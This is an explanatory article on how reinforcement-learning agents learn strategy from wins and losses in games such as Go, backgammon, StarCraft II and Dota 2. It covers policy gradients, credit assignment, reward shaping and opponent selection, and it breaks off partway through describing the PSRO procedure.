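# How AI agents learn strategy from winning and losing in multi-agent games

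## What it means for an agent to learn from winning and losing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well it did. In a multi-agent game, several agents act in the same match as rivals, teammates or both, and the simplest reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward in later games. Agents trained largely in this way have reached expert human level or better at backgammon, Go, chess and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, using openings, sacrifices and ambushes that nobody programmed.

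### One short match

In a small war game for two players, each player builds a farm, trains a soldier or attacks on each turn, and whoever destroys the other's farms wins. The agent's rule for choosing among these actions is its policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and it gives every possible action a probability. On the first turn, it might give "build a farm" 50 percent, "train a soldier" 40 percent and "attack" 10 percent. The agent picks an action at random using these probabilities and builds a farm. It then builds two more. On the fourth turn the opponent attacks with three soldiers and wins. The agent's reward is zero on every turn until the end, when it is −1. Researchers call a reward that comes this rarely a sparse reward.

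A training algorithm now uses the record of the match to adjust the weights, making the agent slightly less likely to repeat its choices in the same positions. The 50 percent might become 49.9. The opponent's reward is +1, so the opponent's choices become slightly more likely. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course* teaches the same rule, in which a high total reward raises the probabilities of the actions taken and a low one lowers them.

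"Observing" a loss means no more than this. At no point does the agent look back over the match and conclude that it needed soldiers, and if it started another match a second later it would play almost exactly as before. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned by this rule for part of its training. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, write it as

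change in weights ∝ z × (gradient of log p(a | s))

where p(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to move a in position s, the gradient is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that move more likely, and z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. The same z applies to every move that the player made in the game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the developer's public page on the program, describes it as learning from its mistakes, which is true only loosely. The algorithm had no list of mistakes. In a lost game it made the good moves less likely along with the bad ones.

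The method works because errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many games. Suppose that opening with a farm is sound and leads to a win 55 times in 100. Over 10,000 games that begin with a farm, the algorithm pushes the move up 5,500 times and down 4,500 times, for a net gain of 1,000 if all the pushes are equal. Building a third farm with no soldiers might win only 40 times in 100, for a net loss of 2,000 over the same number of games. A single match would not be enough to show which move is better. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as games get longer.

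Most systems also train a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from a given position. After many games like the one above, it might predict −0.6 for the position with three farms and no soldiers, meaning a probable loss. The algorithm trains the function by comparing its predictions with what happened. A good value function lets the agent learn from a move before the match ends, because a drop in the prediction from +0.2 to −0.6 suggests that the move was a mistake.

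In self-play, an agent plays against its current self or its own past versions, so a developer can generate as many games as the computers allow, and the opponents improve along with the agent. The imagined game is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's +1 is always the other's −1.

A developer can also start by training the network to imitate human players. The algorithm uses records of human games to raise the probability of the action the human took in each position. Who won doesn't affect this step unless the developer selects the games by result. The network picks up good and bad human habits, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen or weaken.

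Researchers usually measure progress with an Elo rating, a skill number calculated from game results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the scale Silver and colleagues used, a gap of 230 points gives the higher-rated player a 79 percent chance of winning. Dota 2 researchers use a similar rating called TrueSkill, and StarCraft II has its own, MMR. All of these ratings reduce a player's strength to one number, so they cannot represent three strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

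### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game that people mostly play one against one. To win, a player must gather resources, construct production buildings, raise an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). Each player picks one of three alien races and may direct hundreds of units. Players can typically see only the parts of the map where they have units, and must send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. The game has no turns and lasts from a few minutes to an hour. An early decision about what to build may not show its effect until the armies meet. The number of possible actions depends on how one counts them. The 2017 interface, which copied human pointing and clicking, allowed about 10⁸ at any moment. The later agent AlphaStar chose an action type, any subset of its units, a target and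 the time of its next action. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at about 10²⁶ choices per step.

The 2017 environment offered two rewards. One depended only on the final win, tie or loss. The other followed the game's running score, which rises as a player mines resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. Researchers call this kind of intermediate feedback a shaped reward. It makes credit assignment easier because it arrives throughout the game, but Vinyals and colleagues note that this score is not zero-sum and correlates with winning only to some extent, so an agent could learn to raise it without learning to win.

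In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the "ancient", a large structure in the enemy base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards each base, and players kill them for gold, which buys equipment. A team sees only the area near its own units and buildings. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), a game lasts about 45 minutes. The agent described in the paper acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 steps per game, and at an average step it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. By the paper's figures, chess lasts about 80 moves with some 35 legal choices at each, and Go about 150 moves with some 250. Having five heroes on a side makes credit assignment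 harder still, because a win may be due entirely to one of them.

### From backgammon to video games

For decades the strongest game programs learned little or nothing from results. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces their standard design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. These programs searched through possible continuations and used an evaluation function to score the positions at the end of them. In chess, human experts supplied much of the knowledge in those scores.

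TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned its evaluation function by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. It estimated the expected outcome of each position it could move to, and the program played the move with the best estimate. After every move, the algorithm shifted earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. The outcome thus changed the evaluation function, which in turn changed the moves the program chose.

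The first games were aimless and could run to several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games the network had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces and protecting its own, but subtler ideas took tens of thousands of games. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, it roughly equalled Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. For the versions that came close to the best humans, Tesauro added hand-designed descriptions of the board to the input, and later a short search. One of these versions lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

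TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played some opening rolls by slotting, which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of gaining a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. After a few leading players tried it and won tournaments, slotting virtually disappeared from competition. The tournament results are more independent evidence for the new move than the program's own analysis.

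Such methods took another two decades to succeed at Go. Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time. They then had it play against randomly chosen past versions of itself, with reward only at the end of each game. The resulting network won more than 80 percent of its games against the one trained only by imitation. They also trained a value network to predict the winner, and combined the networks with a search that looks ahead through likely continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

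In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, commentators first took Move 37 for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. AlphaGo was searching as it played, so the move, often cited as an example of learned creativity, cannot be credited to the policy network alone. The search worked better with a policy network trained to imitate human moves than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best.

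In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started from random play, generated 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It rediscovered standard human corner sequences and came to prefer others that were new. It learned ladders, a long capturing pattern that human beginners meet early, surprisingly late. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

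The learning rule had changed too. For each position, a search first produces a set of move probabilities, π, that is usually better than the network's own, p. Training then reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part is the error between the predicted result v and the actual result z. The second shrinks as the network's probabilities approach those of the search. A loss therefore does not directly push down the moves that preceded it, as it did in AlphaGo's policy training. It lowers the value of the positions along the way, and later searches steer around them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess, to shogi (Japanese chess) and to Go under the name AlphaZero, with a draw counting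 as 0. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero lost none.

In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, unlike in board games, players can't see everything. The learning agents that Vinyals and colleagues tested in 2017 made no significant progress on the full game of StarCraft II. Two years later, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human StarCraft II players, and OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2.

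### What the evidence has to settle

Strong play alone does not show where the strategy came from. AlphaGo and AlphaStar began with human games, the best versions of TD-Gammon had hand-designed inputs, and the Dota 2 agent earned reward for collecting resources as well as for winning. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that learning from the final result can be enough in Go, given search and perfect information. It is unclear whether it is enough in a game with hidden information and 20,000 steps. Where it is not, the tactics must come partly from the human examples, the extra rewards or the choice of opponents, and it would be useful to know how much.

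The tactics an agent learns may also be poor. Tesauro thought that dice had helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions, and warned that in a game without chance, a self-trained program might settle on "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself. A tactic that is sound in one game may still be useless in another. AlphaZero learned three games with one algorithm but used a separate network for each, so its results don't show whether skill at chess helps with shogi.

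No single kind of evidence can answer all of this. Theory can prove where a learning rule leads, but only under assumptions that a large video game may not meet. A single large training run can prove that something is possible, but it gives much weaker evidence about why. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from investigating every detail of their system, and that they settled some major details without full ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to measure its contribution. Studies that follow an agent through training can show when a tactic appeared, but this doesn't establish what caused it. Controlled comparisons give the best evidence about causes, but usually at a reduced scale. AlphaStar's comparisons, for example, used one map and one pairing of races.

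Matches against outsiders test whether the tactics are sound, but much depends on how the matches are set up. AlphaStar earned its rating in anonymous online games, which Vinyals and colleagues point out did not directly measure how far opponents could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Language models offer the most direct way to study whether skill carries over, because researchers can train a model on a game and then test it on problems unrelated to games. But such a model has already learned a great deal from text, so a gain after training may come from drawing out an existing ability rather than acquiring a new one.

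## Theory: how one result changes thousands of earlier decisions

AlphaGo's rule made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. It is a simple case of the policy gradient, a method that estimates which small change to the weights would raise the agent's average reward fastest. The same formula applies to a four-turn war game and a 20,000-step Dota 2 match, but its estimates are far noisier in the longer game. Most later refinements reduce this noise.

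### The policy gradient

An agent's average reward is the sum, over all possible games, of each game's reward R times its probability P. Adjusting the agent's weights changes how likely a particular game is, but not its reward. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the sum, over all possible games, of R times the gradient of P.

Nobody can list every possible game, so the agent can't compute this sum directly. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of the company's teaching material, rewrites the sum using a rule from calculus. The gradient of log P equals the gradient of P divided by P, so R times the gradient of P equals P times R times the gradient of log P. Each term is now weighted by P, which makes the sum an average over games that the agent can estimate by playing some of them.

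The probability of a game is a long product. Each step contributes the policy's probability for the action the agent took, multiplied by the probability of whatever the game and the other players did next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The behaviour of the game and the other players does not depend on the agent's weights, so it drops out of the gradient, leaving

gradient of average reward = average over games of R × (sum over steps of the gradient of log p(a | s))

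The algorithm therefore needs only records of games and the policy's own probabilities, not a model of the rules or the opponent. The opponent still affects which games occur and who wins them, so the formula gives the best direction against the opponents in the sample, which may be a bad direction against others.

Imitation learning uses nearly the same expression as the policy gradient. It aims to raise log p(a | s) for the demonstrator's actions, and it cannot outperform the demonstrator (Stanford University course slides, 2026). The policy gradient applies the expression to the agent's own actions and multiplies it by the result, so with practice the agent can outperform the examples it started from.

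A single number, R, multiplies the term for every step, so one result affects thousands of decisions at once. This method is crude, and *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that the noise gets worse as games get longer, because each action's effect is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it.

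### Attack or retreat

The first improvement is to compare the result with what the agent could have expected. Suppose an agent reaches a position where it attacks or retreats with probability 0.5 each. It wins 30 percent of games after attacking and 60 percent after retreating. If a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss gives −1, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for attacking and 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for retreating. The value of the position is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, which is −0.1. The advantage of an action is its average reward minus the value of the position, so attacking has an advantage of −0.3 and retreating has an advantage of +0.3.

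Policy networks usually produce a number for each action, called a preference or logit, and convert the preferences into probabilities with a function called softmax. It raises e to the power of each preference and divides by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for one action's preference, in a problem with a single decision, as the action's probability times its advantage. With two actions this becomes

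gradient for "attack" = p(1 − p) × (worth of attacking − worth of retreating)

where p is the probability of attacking. Here it is 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15. If the algorithm multiplies the gradient by a step size of 0.1, the preference for attacking falls by 0.015, the preference for retreating rises by as much, and the chance of an attack drops from 50 percent to about 49.3 percent.

That is the average update. In practice the algorithm sees one game at a time and uses the result minus the value, −0.1, as its estimate of the advantage:

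| What happened | Share of games | Result minus value | Push on the preference for attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked and won | 15% | +1.1 | +0.55 |
| Attacked and lost | 35% | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Retreated and won | 30% | +1.1 | −0.55 |
| Retreated and lost | 20% | −0.9 | +0.45 |

The average of the four pushes, weighted by their shares, is −0.15, which matches the formula. But in 35 games out of 100, the push goes the wrong way because the agent attacked and happened to win or retreated and happened to lose.

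Subtracting the value does not bias the average update. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the gradient of log p averages to zero over the agent's choices. Schulman and colleagues use this fact to prove that the algorithm can subtract any quantity that does not depend on the action taken without adding bias. The subtraction can remove a lot of noise. In a position that the agent wins 95 percent of the time, the raw result is usually 1, so it would push up almost every action. Subtracting the value of 0.9 makes a win count for 0.1 and a loss for −1.9, and the average squared size of the signal falls from 1 to 0.19.

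### Why avoidance lasts

The same formula explains how an agent learns to avoid something. As the probability of attacking falls, so does p(1 − p), from 0.25 when the agent attacks half the time to 0.0099 when it attacks 1 percent of the time. Suppose the agent has since learned to control its soldiers better, and attacking is now the better move by the same margin of 0.6. The average push towards attacking is then about 0.006 instead of 0.15, so relearning starts about 25 times more slowly. A successful attack still produces a large push, but relearning is slow because the agent attacks in only one game in a hundred, and the other 99 games contain almost no information about attacking.

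Recovery takes longer the further the avoidance has gone. With the same margin and a step size of 0.1, the formula gives about 110 average updates to climb from 10 percent back to 50 percent, about 900 from 1 percent, and about 8,400 from 0.1 percent. Nearly half of the updates in the climb from 1 percent are needed just to reach 2 percent. The fall is just as slow at the low end, so an agent that has almost stopped attacking has usually had a long run of evidence against it. That evidence may be out of date, because the agent's other skills or its opponents were different then.

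A third option can make things worse. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by choosing the best action 1 percent of the time, the second best 5 percent and the worst 94 percent. Both good actions gain on the worst one, but the second best starts out five times as common as the best, so the policy's preference for it grows faster and it comes to dominate. By then the best action is rare and only slightly better than what the agent already does, and the standard method needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape. In earlier work by Mei and colleagues, the method succeeded quickly when the two starting figures were swapped, so that the best action had 5 percent. An adequate tactic that an agent finds early can therefore delay a better one for a long time, even when the algorithm has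 the exact value of each action.

Mei and colleagues proved that the standard method eventually reaches the best action when given exact gradients. Their proof covers policies that store a separate preference for every action in every position, whereas a neural network shares its weights between positions. Sharing may shorten the recovery, because success with attacks in one kind of position can make them more likely in another, but it can also spread an outdated tendency to avoid them.

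The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Mei and colleagues proved that it speeds up learning considerably in their setting but makes the final policy slightly suboptimal. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both used a version of it. Mei and Osband propose weighting each update by a factor that depends on the advantage multiplied by the action's surprisal, −log p. A rare action then keeps most of its influence if it turns out well and loses nearly all of it if it turns out badly. This removes the trap in their theory, but they constructed a case with shared weights where the method settles on a suboptimal policy.

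Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, has a widely used safeguard that slows recovery further. The safeguard stops raising or lowering an action's probability once it has changed by a set proportion since the agent collected the data. If the limit is 20 percent, an action at 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent, while an action at 90 percent can rise all the way to 100 percent. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, reports that the upper limit mostly restrained choices with probabilities below 0.2. It loosens the upper limit but leaves the lower one unchanged, because a looser lower limit would let rare choices fall to zero.

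### Passing a result back through a long game

To judge a move before the game ends, the algorithm compares the value function's prediction for the new position with its prediction for the old one:

δ = r + γ × V(next position) − V(current position)

Here V is the value function's prediction, r is any reward received on that step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1 and the game gives no reward until the end, δ is the change in the prediction. If the value function is exactly right, δ equals, on average, the action's advantage.

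Temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, trains the value function from the same quantity. After each step the algorithm moves V(current position) a little towards r + γ × V(next position). At the start of training the predictions are uninformative, and a loss lowers only the prediction for the last position. When a later game passes through that position, the prediction for the position before it drops as well. Over many games the effect of the loss spreads back towards the opening, even though each update uses only the reward and prediction from one step ahead.

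A four-move game that ends in a loss shows how this helps the policy. The value function predicts 0.1 before the first move, then 0.2, −0.5 and −0.6 before the next three, and the result is −1. The changes are therefore +0.1, −0.7, −0.1 and −0.4. They add up to −1.1, the difference between the result and the first prediction, so they divide the total change among the moves and attribute most of it to the second.

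How far to trust this division depends on how good the predictions are. If V is wrong about the position after the second move, the algorithm will blame the wrong action, however many games it sees. Schulman and colleagues regard such bias as more harmful than noise, because more data reduces noise but can leave a biased method stuck on a poor policy. Their solution, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds later changes to the estimate with steadily decreasing weights:

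estimated advantage = δ₁ + (γλ) × δ₂ + (γλ)² × δ₃ + …

where δ₁ belongs to the move under judgement, δ₂ to the next move, and so on. The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the algorithm relies completely on the value function, and at 1 it uses the actual result minus the prediction. For the game above, with γ set to 1, the estimates are:

| Move | Prediction before → after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
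|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 → 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.33 | −1.10 |
| Second | 0.2 → −0.5 | −0.70 | −0.85 | −1.20 |
| Third | −0.5 → −0.6 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Fourth | −0.6 → −1 (result) | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

At λ = 1, the sound first move gets almost as much blame as the bad second move. At λ = 0, it gets a little credit, which is correct only if the predictions are accurate.

Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not on games. A two-legged robot learned a fast, stable run from the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice, with the best results when λ was between 0.96 and 0.99. With λ = 0, they reported excessive bias and poor performance. In another task, standing up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so the best setting depends on the problem.

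In Dota 2, Berner and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so the weights fade over about 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play, and later events affect the credit an action gets mainly through the value function. Their system also sent off the record of play before games finished, in pieces of 256 steps, or about 34 seconds. A typical game yields nearly 80 pieces, and only the last contains the win or loss. The great majority of updates therefore used no final result, only predictions and the smaller rewards the heroes had collected in those 34 seconds.

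### How far ahead the agent is trained to look

The discount factor limits how much a distant result can count. A reward k steps away has the weight γ^k, and the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). Berner and colleagues multiply this by the game time per step, T, to get a horizon in seconds:

H = T / (1 − γ)

A reward one horizon away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. OpenAI's agent acted every 0.133 seconds, so a γ of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of 180 seconds. OpenAI also describes this discounting by its half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half as much, which is about 69 percent of the horizon. In one run, its researchers raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the original work on PPO was half a second.

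Even these horizons are short compared with a 45-minute game. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win at the end of the game has less than a millionth of its full weight at the opening move. With a horizon of 12 minutes, it has about 2 percent. Under the shorter horizon, the final result can have had almost no direct influence on how the agent opened, so the agent must have learned its openings mainly from rewards that arrived sooner, such as gold.

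To test longer horizons, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training under several horizon settings. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the version it started from. The gains shrank but continued up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. They conclude that the algorithm can assign credit correctly over many minutes. Because the agent was already skilled, the experiment does not show that an untrained agent could learn with such a long horizon.

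A discount also changes what counts as good play. When a win in three minutes is worth 37 percent of a win now, the agent has a reason to finish quickly, and a losing agent has a reason to stall, since a later loss counts for less. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar on its final reward without a discount because their goal was to win, regardless of how long it took. Schulman and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as a way to reduce noise, but one that biases the update even if the value function is perfectly accurate.

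### Payments along the way

The other way to deal with a distant result is to reward the agent for intermediate events, with the shaped rewards described in the previous section. When OpenAI showed its first Dota 2 program in 2017 without explaining how it worked, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan guessed that it used shaped rewards. He wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that shaped rewards are easier to learn from if they are designed well, but can be a "huge pain" to tune. The OpenAI Five team drew up its list of rewards at the start, based on its members' knowledge of the game.

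Such bonuses can change which strategy earns the most reward. Suppose an agent in the small war game is ahead. If it attacks the enemy's last farm now, it will win 90 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.8. If it waits and kills enemy soldiers as they appear, it will win only 60 percent of the time, for an average of 0.2, but it will kill 20 more soldiers. With a bonus of 0.05 per kill, waiting earns 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, which is more than attacking earns, even though the agent wins less often.

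In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and earn the reward again on every lap. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites their work as an early case in which shaping damaged the best policy. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

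Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which payments are safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every position s, and pays the agent

γ × Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

on each step. When the payments are added up over a game with the same discount, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first and last terms. If the potential is zero once the game is over, the total is −Φ(starting position), whatever the agent did. Every strategy gets the same bonus, so the best strategy stays the best.

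In the war game, the potential could be 0.05 times the agent's lead in soldiers. If we ignore the discount, a kill still earns 0.05 at once, which helps with credit assignment, but the agent loses 0.05 whenever the enemy trains a replacement. Killing soldiers for its own sake then earns nothing over the whole game, and attacking the farm is again the better choice, by 0.8 to 0.2. Similarly, an agent riding a bicycle in a loop would lose on one half of the loop what it had earned on the other.

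Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the game, any other kind of added payment can make a worse strategy the best one. The only exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Some of these other payments can still be harmless in a particular game, such as a fixed reward per kill where the side with more kills always wins, but the theorem does not guarantee that a given game is like that.

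The theorem has limits in competitive games. It concerns one decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules of behaviour, so it covers an agent facing an unchanging opponent but not self-play, where the opponent keeps changing. It also describes the best policy, which an agent may never reach. A badly chosen potential doesn't change the best policy, but it can still misdirect training for a long time.

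The ideal potential would be the true value of each position. Schulman and colleagues show that, with shaping based on this potential, the reward at each step would capture the whole effect of the action taken there. Designers don't know the true values, but a learned value function, V, approximates them. Generalized advantage estimation is this same kind of shaping, with V as the potential and a steeper discount, γλ. An agent with a value function is in effect producing its own intermediate rewards, which improve as its predictions do.

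### Why even matches teach most

However the algorithm divides up a result, the result has to contain some information. If the agent wins with probability p, a reward of +1 or −1 has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of

4p(1 − p)

which is 1 at a win rate of 50 percent and about 0.04 at 99 percent. Against an opponent that it beats 99 times in 100, the agent expects 0.98. Each win exceeds the expectation by only 0.02, and the one game that could teach it a good deal is the loss.

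The variance also limits how much an agent can learn from the final result. The average update is the covariance between the result and the summed gradients of log p, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the result is 1 in an even match and 0.2 at a 99 percent win rate, so if the gradients have the same spread, the largest possible average update is one fifth as large at 99 percent. It is zero for an agent that always wins or always loses.

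Some methods for training language models have the same limit. The model answers a question several times, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and so is the gradient. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes how *DAPO* discards such questions and samples more until every question in the batch has both right and wrong answers.

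A designer can adjust an agent's win rate by choosing its opponents. One of the matchmaking rules that Vinyals and colleagues used for AlphaStar picks each past version in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that version. This is the variance formula without the factor of 4. If neither side of the game has a built-in advantage, self-play against an identical copy keeps the win rate at 50 percent as the agent improves.

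A high variance doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from a match, however. If two players toss a coin for the win, the variance is also 1, but neither can learn anything from the result. The variance also doesn't measure what an even match teaches. Two copies of the same agent may be evenly matched because they share a weakness that neither knows how to attack. For most of AlphaStar's training games against past versions, Vinyals and colleagues therefore favoured the opponents that beat the agent most often, and used the x(1 − x) rule chiefly for agents that were struggling to win.

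## Theory: why the choice of opponents decides what is learned

A win shows only that a strategy works against the opponent who lost. In the small war game, an agent that attacks early beats an opponent that builds only farms, so training makes early attacks more likely. The same attack may fail against an opponent that trains two soldiers first, but the agent can't learn this until it plays against one.

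In some games the choice of opponent hardly matters. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent has a rating f and

result of v against w = f(v) − f(w)

where the result is a number such as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A change that raises f(v) then helps equally against every opponent, so training against any of them leads to the same best agent. If win rates follow the Elo formula, a much weaker opponent slows learning down but doesn't change its direction. Self-play suits such games. It relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions.

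### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, each new agent can beat the one before it without any overall progress. Suppose the first agent always plays rock, and each new agent learns the best response to its predecessor. The second plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor in every game, so testing only against the predecessor would suggest constant progress, even though the fourth agent is identical to the first.

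In 1951 George Brown proposed a different rule, fictitious play, in which each new move is the best answer to the average of all past moves. Against a record of R rocks, P papers and S scissors, rock scores S − P, paper scores R − S and scissors scores P − R, and the best answer is the move with the highest score. The table starts with one rock, and ties go to the move played least so far.

| Games | Move chosen | Rocks / papers / scissors so far | Score of rock / paper / scissors against this record |
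|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / +1 / −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 / 1 / 0 | −1 / +1 / 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1 / 2 / 0 | −2 / +1 / +1 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 1 | −1 / 0 / +1 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0 / −1 / +1 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 3 | +1 / −2 / +1 |
| 7–9 | Rock | 4 / 2 / 3 | +1 / +1 / −2 |
| 10–12 | Paper | 4 / 5 / 3 | −2 / +1 / +1 |
| 13–15 | Scissors | 4 / 5 / 6 | +1 / −2 / +1 |
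| 298–300 | Paper | 100 / 101 / 99 | −2 / +1 / +1 |

The average of the first n moves approaches one third of each move as n grows. A strategy's exploitability is the amount a perfectly informed opponent could win against it. Here the best answer to the first n moves gains only one point over n games, so the exploitability of the average is 1/n of a point per game, or 1/6 after six games and 1/300 after 300.

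The moves themselves keep cycling forever through runs of three rocks, three papers and three scissors, and a developer who kept only the newest agent would have one that always plays paper. If ties go to the move just played, the runs instead lengthen to 3, 6, 9 and 12, and exploitability falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

In the game's Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability one third. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

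### Learning the average in longer games

In a longer game, a complete strategy must specify an action for every situation. The number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so there are too many to list and count. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) replaced both halves of the calculation with machine learning.

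In each round of the method, the agents first play one another, sometimes using their average strategy and sometimes their newest best response. Each agent keeps one memory of its experience against the opponents and another of its own behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the first memory produces an approximate best response to the opponents' average play, and imitation learning on the second updates the average of the agent's own past strategies.

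Averaging takes some care. Suppose that one past strategy always marches to the enemy base and another always stays at home. At the enemy base, the average strategy should follow only the first, because the second never gets there. The correct rule is

average probability of action a in situation s ∝ sum over past strategies of w × x(s) × p(a | s)

where w is the weight of the past strategy and x(s) is the probability that its own choices allow the game to reach s. Imitating moves from whole recorded games gives these weights automatically, since a strategy supplies examples only for the situations it reached.

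Heinrich and colleagues tested the method on small poker games, where they could calculate exploitability. One game had about 10 million states but only some 4,000 situations that the players could tell apart. In that game, with realistic assumptions about the players' cards, the learning method reduced exploitability to 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exploitability of an exact version that examined every state was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. The exact version did better in Leduc poker, a six-card game. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether the learning method is guaranteed to converge if each round gets only a limited amount of computation.

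Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used two neural networks, one for the best response and one for the average strategy. In Leduc poker their agent approached an equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. The agent normally stored an even sample of its own behaviour from all of training. When Heinrich and Silver had it store only recent play, training diverged, which supports the theory's emphasis on the whole past.

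### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, including the hopeless beginners from the start of training. Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, uses the results of matches to decide how much weight each deserves. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this procedure:

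1. Start with one policy for each player, which acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and enter the average results in a payoff table.
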